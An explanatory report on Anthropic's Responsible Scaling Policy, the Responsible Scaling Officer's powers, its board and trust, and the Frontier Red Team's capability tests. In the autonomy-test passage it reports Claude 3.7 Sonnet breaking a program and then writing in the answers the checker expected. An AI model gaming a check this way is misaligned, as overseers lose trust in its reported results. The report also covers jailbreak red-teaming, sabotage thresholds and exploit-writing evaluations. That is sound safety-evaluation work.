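# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers and the Leadership of Its Frontier Red Team

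## Anthropic's safety policy and the people who run it

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Among them, Dario Amodei is chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board, and Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. Sam McCandlish, another founder, was chief technology officer in October 2024, when he handed Kaplan the job of carrying out the company's safety policy. Jack Clark, also a founder, has led its policy work. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, opening 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

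Anthropic's safety policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published it in September 2023 and was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) credited the general framework to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities.

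No law required Anthropic to write such a document in 2023. Writing one fits a strategy that Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In this strategy, a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose the company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to stop losing recruits.

### Thresholds, safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels used by American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, where each level requires stricter precautions than the one below. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the risk changes, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. An ASL is the set of safeguards that Anthropic must have in place once a model reaches that threshold. Some safeguards concern containment, mainly preventing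 theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Others concern deployment and limit what users can get the model to do.

In 2023 Anthropic assigned ASL-1 to systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model. It put Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2. A model at that level might supply bioweapons information that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be useful. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks. It had not yet defined ASL-4, but committed to doing so before training any ASL-3 model. Anthropic conceded that the comparison with biology is weakest for the higher ASLs, because they deal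 with systems that nobody has built, whereas the top biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens.

The first version also committed Anthropic to testing its models every time "effective compute" grew fourfold during training. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without any improvements in training technique.) Anthropic aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the level that worried it. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could therefore grow at most fourfold before the next, and would still be below that level when the test was triggered.

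Anthropic promised that if a test raised an alarm and the safeguards for the next level were ready, it would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the model. If the test turned out to be too cautious, staff would write a better one and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already gone past it, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

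In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it would not count other companies' language models when measuring risk, because a rival's dangerous model would not make one of Anthropic's own acceptable.

The promise lasted more than two years. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk at acceptable levels. Version 3.0 made the commitment conditional because, Anthropic argued, if one developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to delay only in certain situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The company may still choose to pause at other times.

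It has recently used that freedom, at least for releases. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In his November essay, Amodei argues for slowing development rather than stopping it, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

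### The versions so far

Anthropic keeps a public page of past versions, and each new edition carries a change log. Between them they give this sequence:

- Version 1.0 (19 September 2023): the original text, with the ASLs and the promise to pause.
- Version 2.0 (15 October 2024): separated capability thresholds from ASLs, which from then on meant safeguards only, and replaced pre-set tests with a duty to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold.
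- Version 2.1 (31 March 2025): added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the threshold for AI research in two.
- Version 2.2 (14 May 2025): took sophisticated insiders out of the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand.
- Version 3.0 (24 February 2026): a complete rewrite, which introduced Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry.
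- Version 3.1 (2 April 2026): clarified the threshold for automated research and stated outright that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit.
- Version 3.2 (29 April 2026): let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May 2026): revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 (8 July 2026): revised the automated research threshold again, and cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

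Version 3.4 appears to be still in force in early December 2026. On 19 October, Anthropic published a roadmap with plans for a companion framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The ASLs are now much less important. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, so it uses ASLs only to describe safeguards it already has. It still uses thresholds, of which there are four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to invent new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, most immediately inside AI companies. The fourth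 covers automated research and development.

Anthropic would consider that fourth threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold met if AI progress reached double the normal rate, or the company expected it to, as long as automation was plausibly behind much of the increase and further acceleration was likely. If computing power grew threefold and algorithms became three times as efficient in a normal year, the total gain would be ninefold. A year at double speed would bring two years' progress, for a gain of 81-fold.

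On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met this threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it has observed in current models. The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns a trend.

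In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, and METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, thinks the real date may have been four months earlier. Biosafety levels do not work like that. Someone has to judge when Anthropic's threshold has been met, so it matters a good deal who that is.

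### Who does what

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which accompanied version 2.0, gives the clearest public account of how the work is divided. It starts with the Frontier Red Team, which models threats (who might do harm with a model, and how) and assesses what new models can do. Trust & Safety, as the team was called at the time, develops the safeguards on deployed models, and Security and Compliance protects the weights. Alignment Science develops safety measures for ASL-3 and above, tests whether models are themselves misaligned, and stress-tests the company's conclusions. An RSP team drafts the policy, checks compliance and coordinates the other teams. In the same announcement, Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to manage the whole effort, which suggests that coordination had become a full-time job.

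That description dates from October 2024, and some of it will have changed. The red team now describes a broader purpose. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page states the team's mission as speeding up coordination on AI safety by producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defences. The intended readers include policymakers and national security officials.

Under version 3.4 of the policy, internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

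The board and the Trust ordinarily learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. But they must both approve the report when the case relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that a company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic ruled out this argument in its 2023 footnote and now allows heavy reliance on it only with both approvals.

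### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, explains that this form lets directors balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It does not require directors to put safety first, and directors normally answer to the shareholders who elect them. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to change who elects directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who advised the company, describes a group of experts whose power grows over time until they can elect a majority of the board.

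The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, this stock generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no vote on other shareholder business. A company owned jointly by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the general vote, which covers that other business and the election of the remaining directors.

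The Trust has used its power to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, as Anthropic announced. In early October 2026, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Trust elected four of them, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director. As chief executive, Dario Amodei had the casting vote in a tie, so the Trust's directors could not outvote the rest while the seat was vacant.

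Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four trustees in October: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the group; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. A fifth seat was open because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left in August to become an executive at Anthropic. Trustees are independent of management and hold no financial stake, though loops notes that the agreement governing them is not public.

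The Trust has less formal power over the RSP than over the board. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The Trust must be consulted, but its approval is not required. It has a right to regular briefings, and since April 2026 it can call for an outside review of a Risk Report.

### Four people

Four people matter most to the policy. Two are co-founders who have held the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. The other two, Logan Graham and Holden Karnofsky, are not co-founders. Graham leads the Frontier Red Team, which started in November 2022, ten months before the policy. Anthropic drew on its red-teaming work when it placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 in the first version of the policy. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the policy.

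| Person | Role | Dates | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam McCandlish | RSO, while chief technology officer | The policy's first year, to October 2024 | As RSO, quarterly reports to the board and LTBT |
| Jared Kaplan | RSO, while chief science officer | Appointed October 2024 | As RSO, shares Risk Report decisions with the board and LTBT |
| Logan Graham | Head of the Frontier Red Team | Team dates from November 2022 | Jack Clark (as of 2025) |
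| Holden Karnofsky | Member of technical staff, working on the RSP | Joined January 2025 | Jared Kaplan (on joining) |

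## The Responsible Scaling Officer: powers, holders and decisions

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in September 2023, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It made an unnamed member of staff responsible for seeing that the company kept its commitments, but gave them no power to approve or block anything. The RSO had to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust on progress and shortcomings every quarter, and sooner if something had gone badly wrong. Anthropic named the chief executive and the head of information security in its plan for a model that overshot a safety level, but not the RSO.

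### From reporting to deciding

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gave the RSO the power to approve training and deployment decisions, along with six other duties. Version 3.4 (2026) lists six duties in all. Neither list is meant to be complete.

| Matter | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the post | See that the company keeps its commitments | Reduce catastrophic risk, mainly through a well-designed and well-run policy | Implement the policy |
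| Policy changes | No stated role | Proposes them to the board | Proposes them |
| Models | No stated role | Approves training and deployment decisions | Approves development and deployment decisions |
| Contracts | No stated role | Reviews major deployment partnerships | Reviews major contracts of any kind |
| Resources | No stated role | Oversees implementation and sees that it has enough resources | The same |
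| Staff reports of noncompliance | No stated role | Receives and addresses them | The same, but staff can choose another recipient |
| Informing the board | Quarterly reports, and sooner after a serious failure | Prompt notice of noncompliance that poses a material risk | No longer a listed duty |
| Unclear wording | No stated role | Makes judgment calls | Makes judgment calls |

Most of the changes between 2024 and 2026 are small. The biggest is that the officer no longer has a duty to tell the board about serious noncompliance. The company still promises to tell the board, but doesn't make a particular person responsible for doing so. It promises to do this promptly when a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, and quarterly for other reports.

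The RSO also lost two powers that were not on the list. Under version 2.0, a model needed a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, and the RSO could order one earlier. If a model was just below a threshold, the RSO could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. Both powers let the RSO be stricter than the rules without the chief executive's agreement, and neither is in version 3.4. The RSO can still decide alone that the public version of a Risk Report omits too much for outsiders to judge it. That decision triggers an outside review, but only if the report covers models past the automated research threshold. The chief executive, the board and the Trust can each make the same decision.

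### How a Risk Report gets approved

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 30-day gap is the longest that version 3.4 allows.

A report must cover every publicly available model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. These include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In August the company disclosed one unreleased model, which it called Model 2 and does not plan to release.

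Internal experts write the draft. For each threat, they describe what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, then assess whether the benefits justify that risk. They must also review the previous report and say where the company's practice departed from it. In August this review led Anthropic to disclose that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. A personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that nobody had noticed the gap earlier and that the company retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also raised the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, because models now scored near the top of its best tests.

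Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, usually with help from trusted outsiders. Little of this criticism becomes public. However, Anthropic gave the evaluator METR an internal review of the February report and some results of its monitoring for any speed-up in research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether to approve the report. In version 2.0, they had to inform the board and the Trust before a deployment. Now they must inform them "promptly" after approving the report, so the two bodies may have less chance to object in time. In a formal outside review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes that outside reviewers will eventually finish before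 the board and the Trust begin their own reviews.

The procedure changes when Anthropic relies on marginal risk analysis. If the industry as a whole poses a high risk and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its rivals, the report must compare their models and safeguards with its own. It must also explain how much the comparison mattered, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The August ratings were so low that the ordinary procedure was presumably enough.

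Version 3.4 does not state who decides when a role is major. Since the RSO interprets the policy, the RSO may also judge whether their own decision needs the extra approval. The Trust's approval may not be final either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Still, requiring the Trust's approval is a stronger check than version 2.0 offered. A footnote in that version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable ones. This counted as a policy change, which needed the board's approval but only consultation with the Trust.

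The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind after the August one. He thought Anthropic had disclosed a good deal that it could have withheld, some of it alarming, and he was moderately reassured, provided the company had not left out the worst.

### Complaints about the officer

Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it under their own names or anonymously. Under version 3.4 they can choose who receives the report, and the choices must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate, record what it finds and protect the person who reported from retaliation. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member.

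An employee described how this worked while McCandlish was RSO. People submitted reports through an outside company's website, which they could use from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic, and a random password let them continue the exchange anonymously. Reports went to McCandlish by default, but anyone who did not trust him with a report could send it to the board, where Daniela Amodei was responsible for them. The present rule does not specify which board member should receive a complaint, so it could be Dario Amodei, who shares the RSO's most important decisions.

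### McCandlish's year

Sam McCandlish held the post for the policy's first year. He, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei had worked together at OpenAI, where they helped write a 2020 paper on scaling laws. The paper showed that language models improve smoothly and predictably as their size, data and computing power grow. Anthropic's first test schedule depended on this predictability because it timed tests by growth in effective compute. Version 1.0 of the policy links to the paper on the page that defines that term.

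When Anthropic announced version 2.0, it reviewed its past year under the policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had also replaced some of the policy's placeholder tests without being sure whether that required a formal amendment, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic concluded that none of this created more than minimal risk. That is plausible, particularly for the three-day delay, but the company was judging its own work.

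Version 2.0 then relaxed both rules that had caused trouble. It extended the interval for testing accumulated improvements from three months to six because, Anthropic explained, the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. It also let staff change tests without asking the board. In exchange, the company promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, covering procedure but not results. Version 3.4 still includes that promise.

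McCandlish remained chief technology officer until October 2025, when Rahul Patil, formerly of the payments company Stripe, replaced him and McCandlish became chief architect. Kaplan is probably still RSO, although the evidence for December 2026 is thin. Neuronfeed's *Jared Kaplan*, an undated profile, lists him as RSO since October 2024.

### Kaplan and the ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established this. The threshold meant giving significant help to people with basic technical training.

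Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required staff to show that a model was comfortably below a threshold. If they failed, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it, adopt the stricter safeguards and check that the model did not also need ASL-4. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

The safeguards include classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic also rewards people who find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), exempts some trusted users from the classifiers, and protects the model's weights against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

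Version 2.2 had taken effect eight days earlier, and its one change was to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. The policy required Amodei and Kaplan to propose the change and the board to approve it. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is uncomfortable because the officer who had to certify that the company met the standard had just helped make it easier to meet.

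### The automated research threshold

Kaplan's other big decision concerned AI that speeds up AI research, and the policy's wording on this has kept changing. In version 2.0, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, the product of 4.2-fold growth from computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements made after training. Two years of growth at that rate, compressed into one, would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. It treated a forecast of such growth the same as an observation of it.

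The company dropped the fixed figure in later versions but kept the idea of doubling. In July 2026 it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. It also admitted that the threshold had been hard to define. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the August report's coverage date.

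In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner writes that METR, which had read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. I doubt anyone can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so somebody had to make a judgment.

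The judgment changed quickly that autumn, as Zinner shows by comparing three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, and deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. It did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR could not provide these details, because Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing the company's forecasts for future models.

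The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to the Swedish article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 19 November 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading that day. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

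"Activated" suggests a switch, but what follows is mostly a programme of work:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic tests of Claude's alignment, including methods that examine its internal workings
- an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than everyone in the company's public reward programmes combined
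- Risk Reports on all this, with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic had already completed one item, its goal for internal jailbreak testing, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It did so on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes that ran from April to September.

Version 2.2 of the policy was stricter, requiring at least security against theft by states for a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI progress. Version 3.4 instead recommends that level of security for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendation unilaterally.

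The RSO also interprets the wording that determines when Anthropic's strongest remaining commitments apply. These commitments, including the promise to delay development when Anthropic has a clear lead, cover "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. The November declaration concerned a trend, not any one model. But the promise to delay also extends to a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop", so the forecast might satisfy that part of the condition. The condition also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which looks much harder to satisfy.

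### How much depends on two people

In October 2024 a critic on an online forum objected that the new policy ultimately depended on the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Kaplan. Someone replied that the two could only approve or reject a case that staff had made, and the critic partly withdrew the objection.

I think the reply was mostly right about version 2.0. Amodei and Kaplan could not declare a model safe unless staff made the case in writing, and if staff failed to do so, the stricter safeguards applied automatically, as they did with Opus 4. The critic still had a point, because the policy did not define what made a case convincing. The company would also follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive where the policy's wording was unintentionally ambiguous, and they proposed any amendments.

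The objection is stronger against version 3.4. Staff still write the case, but a weak case no longer triggers a fixed set of safeguards, and the two executives decide whether the benefits justify the risk. But more people can now check their reasoning, because at least 200 employees receive the full report and the Trust can order an outside review.

Those checks depend on what staff know. The February report went through the new process without anyone noticing that the filters were off for the contractors, and a stricter RSO with the same information would probably have approved it too.

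## The Frontier Red Team under Logan Graham

Anthropic's staff learn much of what they know about a new model's dangerous abilities from the Frontier Red Team. Graham's team tries to protect society from the company's own models, as Goldman reported in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025), whereas an ordinary red team simulates attacks on its own organisation to find weaknesses in its defences. Graham's team works out what the models could do in the wrong hands and what further abilities next year's models might have.

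Unlike similar groups at other AI companies, the team also has orders to publicise what it finds. Its results go through the company's risk assessments to the chief executive and the RSO, who approve releases. The team also shares them with governments, other companies and the press, and Graham often presents them in person.

### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Graham studied economics at the University of British Columbia, then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and completed a doctorate in machine learning in 2020. He lists short research jobs at the health company Babylon and at X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, in the CV he gave Congress in December 2025. From July 2020 to July 2022 he worked at 10 Downing Street as the prime minister's lead adviser on AI, research funding and technology security. He oversaw the UK's biosecurity strategy and says he conceived and wrote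 its National AI Strategy. He has headed the red team since November 2022.

The team had 11 people in late 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by the newsletter Ben's Bites, and about 15 in September 2025, according to Goldman. Graham's CV, which appears to give the latest public figure, also lists 15 researchers, plus dozens of outside contractors. In 2025 the team included a bioengineer and three physicists, though Graham told Goldman that the quality he most wants is "craftiness".

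Until March 2026, the team belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, while Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. Clark called this a deliberate choice. On 11 March, the company created the Anthropic Institute, a research unit under Clark, and moved the team there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The Institute's other teams study how people use AI and how it affects jobs. In the same announcement, Anthropic put Sarah Heck, formerly of the White House National Security Council, in charge of a separate Public Policy organisation, which argues for the company's positions on matters such as export controls. Graham's team is no longer in the same division as the staff who do this advocacy.

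### What the tests measure

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety report that accompanied the model's release, includes detailed limits and results, some of which appear below.

| Area | Task | Level that would worry Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Complete 13 subtasks on a path to acquiring a virus | Above 80% (below 50% is reassuring) | 69.7% |
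| Biology | Answer 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Autonomy | Fix 42 software faults, each over an hour's work for an engineer | Above 50% | 23% |
| Autonomy | Write a program that removes near-duplicates from a file | 20% of attempts succeed | 13% |
| Cybersecurity | Solve easy hacking challenges (under 3 hours for a person) | None set | 13 of 23 |
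| Cybersecurity | Solve medium ones (3 to 5 hours) | Success in at least three categories, which triggers harder tests | 4 of 13 |

Most of these tests can only rule out a danger. A model is very unlikely to automate AI research if it can't fix a software fault that takes an hour to fix, but it may still be far from doing so even if it can. The tests therefore lose their value as models improve. Anthropic had already stopped relying on one public biology benchmark for this purpose because Claude scored too well on it.

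The biology work began with conversations in which biosecurity experts tried to get harmful information out of a Claude model with its usual monitoring removed. They spent more than 150 hours on this over six months in 2023, according to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The model sometimes answered at an expert's level, and larger models did so more often. Anthropic judged the danger small but fast-growing, and thought it could become real within two to three years. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards 22 months later, so the forecast seems to have been about right.

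By early 2025, Claude had gone within a year from below the level of leading virologists to comfortably above it on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). It was still worse than experts at reading scientific figures. To assess nuclear weapons risks, the company relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests Claude in a classified setting and shares only general findings.

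Novices matter less to the outcome now that ASL-3 safeguards are in place. The harder question is whether a model can substitute for the rare experts needed to invent new weapons, and a trial with novices would not answer it.

In 2025, the autonomy tests measured whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to make a training program run faster. It achieved a sevenfold speed-up, compared with fourfold for the human baseline, but then made further changes that broke the program. Instead of undoing them, it wrote in the answers that the checking software expected, which an automatic pass mark would have missed. Its final version ran slower than the one it had abandoned.

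On the team's blog, Anthropic also describes two looser experiments that have no pass mark. In one, it let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. In the other, it measured how much Claude helped staff operate a robot dog. These experiments are more useful for learning how a model goes wrong than for helping an executive decide whether to release it.

Meanwhile, the formal software tests have little room left for higher scores. According to the blogger Rathod (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 93.9% of the full and generally easier collection from which the company had drawn its 42 faults. This helps explain why Anthropic's recent decisions on automated research have relied so heavily on estimates of the overall pace of progress.

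### Ten days in February 2025

In February 2025, five members of the team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they received the results of a controlled trial. The results indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. They rushed back to a hotel room and studied the data for hours, but could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic held the release for ten days.

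The account comes from TIME's 2026 cover story on Anthropic, which the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya retells. TIME's reporters had good access. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth describes three days at Anthropic's headquarters and nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers. Graham remembered it as "a fun and interesting day".

The experiment was an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

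Anthropic ran the trial both with its own employees and with outsiders recruited through a company called Sepal. In the system card, it gave these averages:

- Outsiders scored 24% without the model and 50% with it.
- Employees scored 27% without the model and 57% with it, and one of them reached 91%.

Either way, the model roughly doubled the score, an uplift of about 2.1. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score of 80% among people using the model would indicate ASL-3 abilities. Its threat analysis also suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk.

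Those last two figures referred to a realistic trial with laboratories and materials, and Anthropic borrowed a similar limit for its written trial. The upper figure could not have been reached in the written trial, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the largest possible uplift from a starting point of 24% is about 4.2 times. Only the lower limit was relevant, and to exceed it the assisted groups would have needed averages above 67% and 76%.

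The results fell short of that, but not by enough to be reassuring. Anthropic reported the assisted groups' scores with margins of about 20 points. If these express uncertainty about the averages, and not just the spread between participants, the true uplift could have been close to 3. Anthropic was also unsure how much a good written plan matters in practice, because experts disagree about how far a lack of hands-on laboratory skill holds a novice back. On the 13-part virology task, the model's result fell in the range where the company could draw no conclusion.

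The deciding factor was that every plan, including the highest-scoring, contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and also found critical errors. The American and British government AI institutes had tested it too, and Anthropic used their analysis. The company concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still far enough from the threshold to be released under ASL-2, but warned that its next model might well not be.

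Hvylya attributes the delay to Anthropic as a company. Under version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then in force, the release decision belonged to Dario Amodei as chief executive and Jared Kaplan as RSO. Graham's team could warn of risks and interpret the data, but it could not stop a launch on its own.

A month later, the team's progress report gave the trial's outcome but didn't mention the delay. The team did argue that this kind of testing helps Anthropic move "faster, not slower", because planning ahead lets the company proceed with confidence. Ten days is a modest delay for a company, so the argument may well be true. But readers in government would have learned more about how the system works from the near miss.

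### Hacking and Project Glasswing

Cybersecurity has since become the team's main public subject. The team measures hacking ability mostly with "capture the flag" contests, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden code. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set written for high-school students to nearly all of it. On Cybench, a harder public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier.

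Contests leave out much of a real attack, such as exploring a network and moving from one machine to the next. So the team worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to build simulated networks of about 50 machines. Claude could not break into them unaided, but with a set of tools the researchers had written, it carried out an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit agency.

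In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge at the first attempt, Rathod writes. The team also tested it on real software, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The blogger brontosaurusrex (2026) quotes the team's account in *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity*.

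After finding a flaw, an attacker must write an exploit, the code that makes use of it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that the team worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. The model could turn flaws into working pieces of an attack and join them into a complete one. They give this as a main reason Anthropic did not release the model generally.

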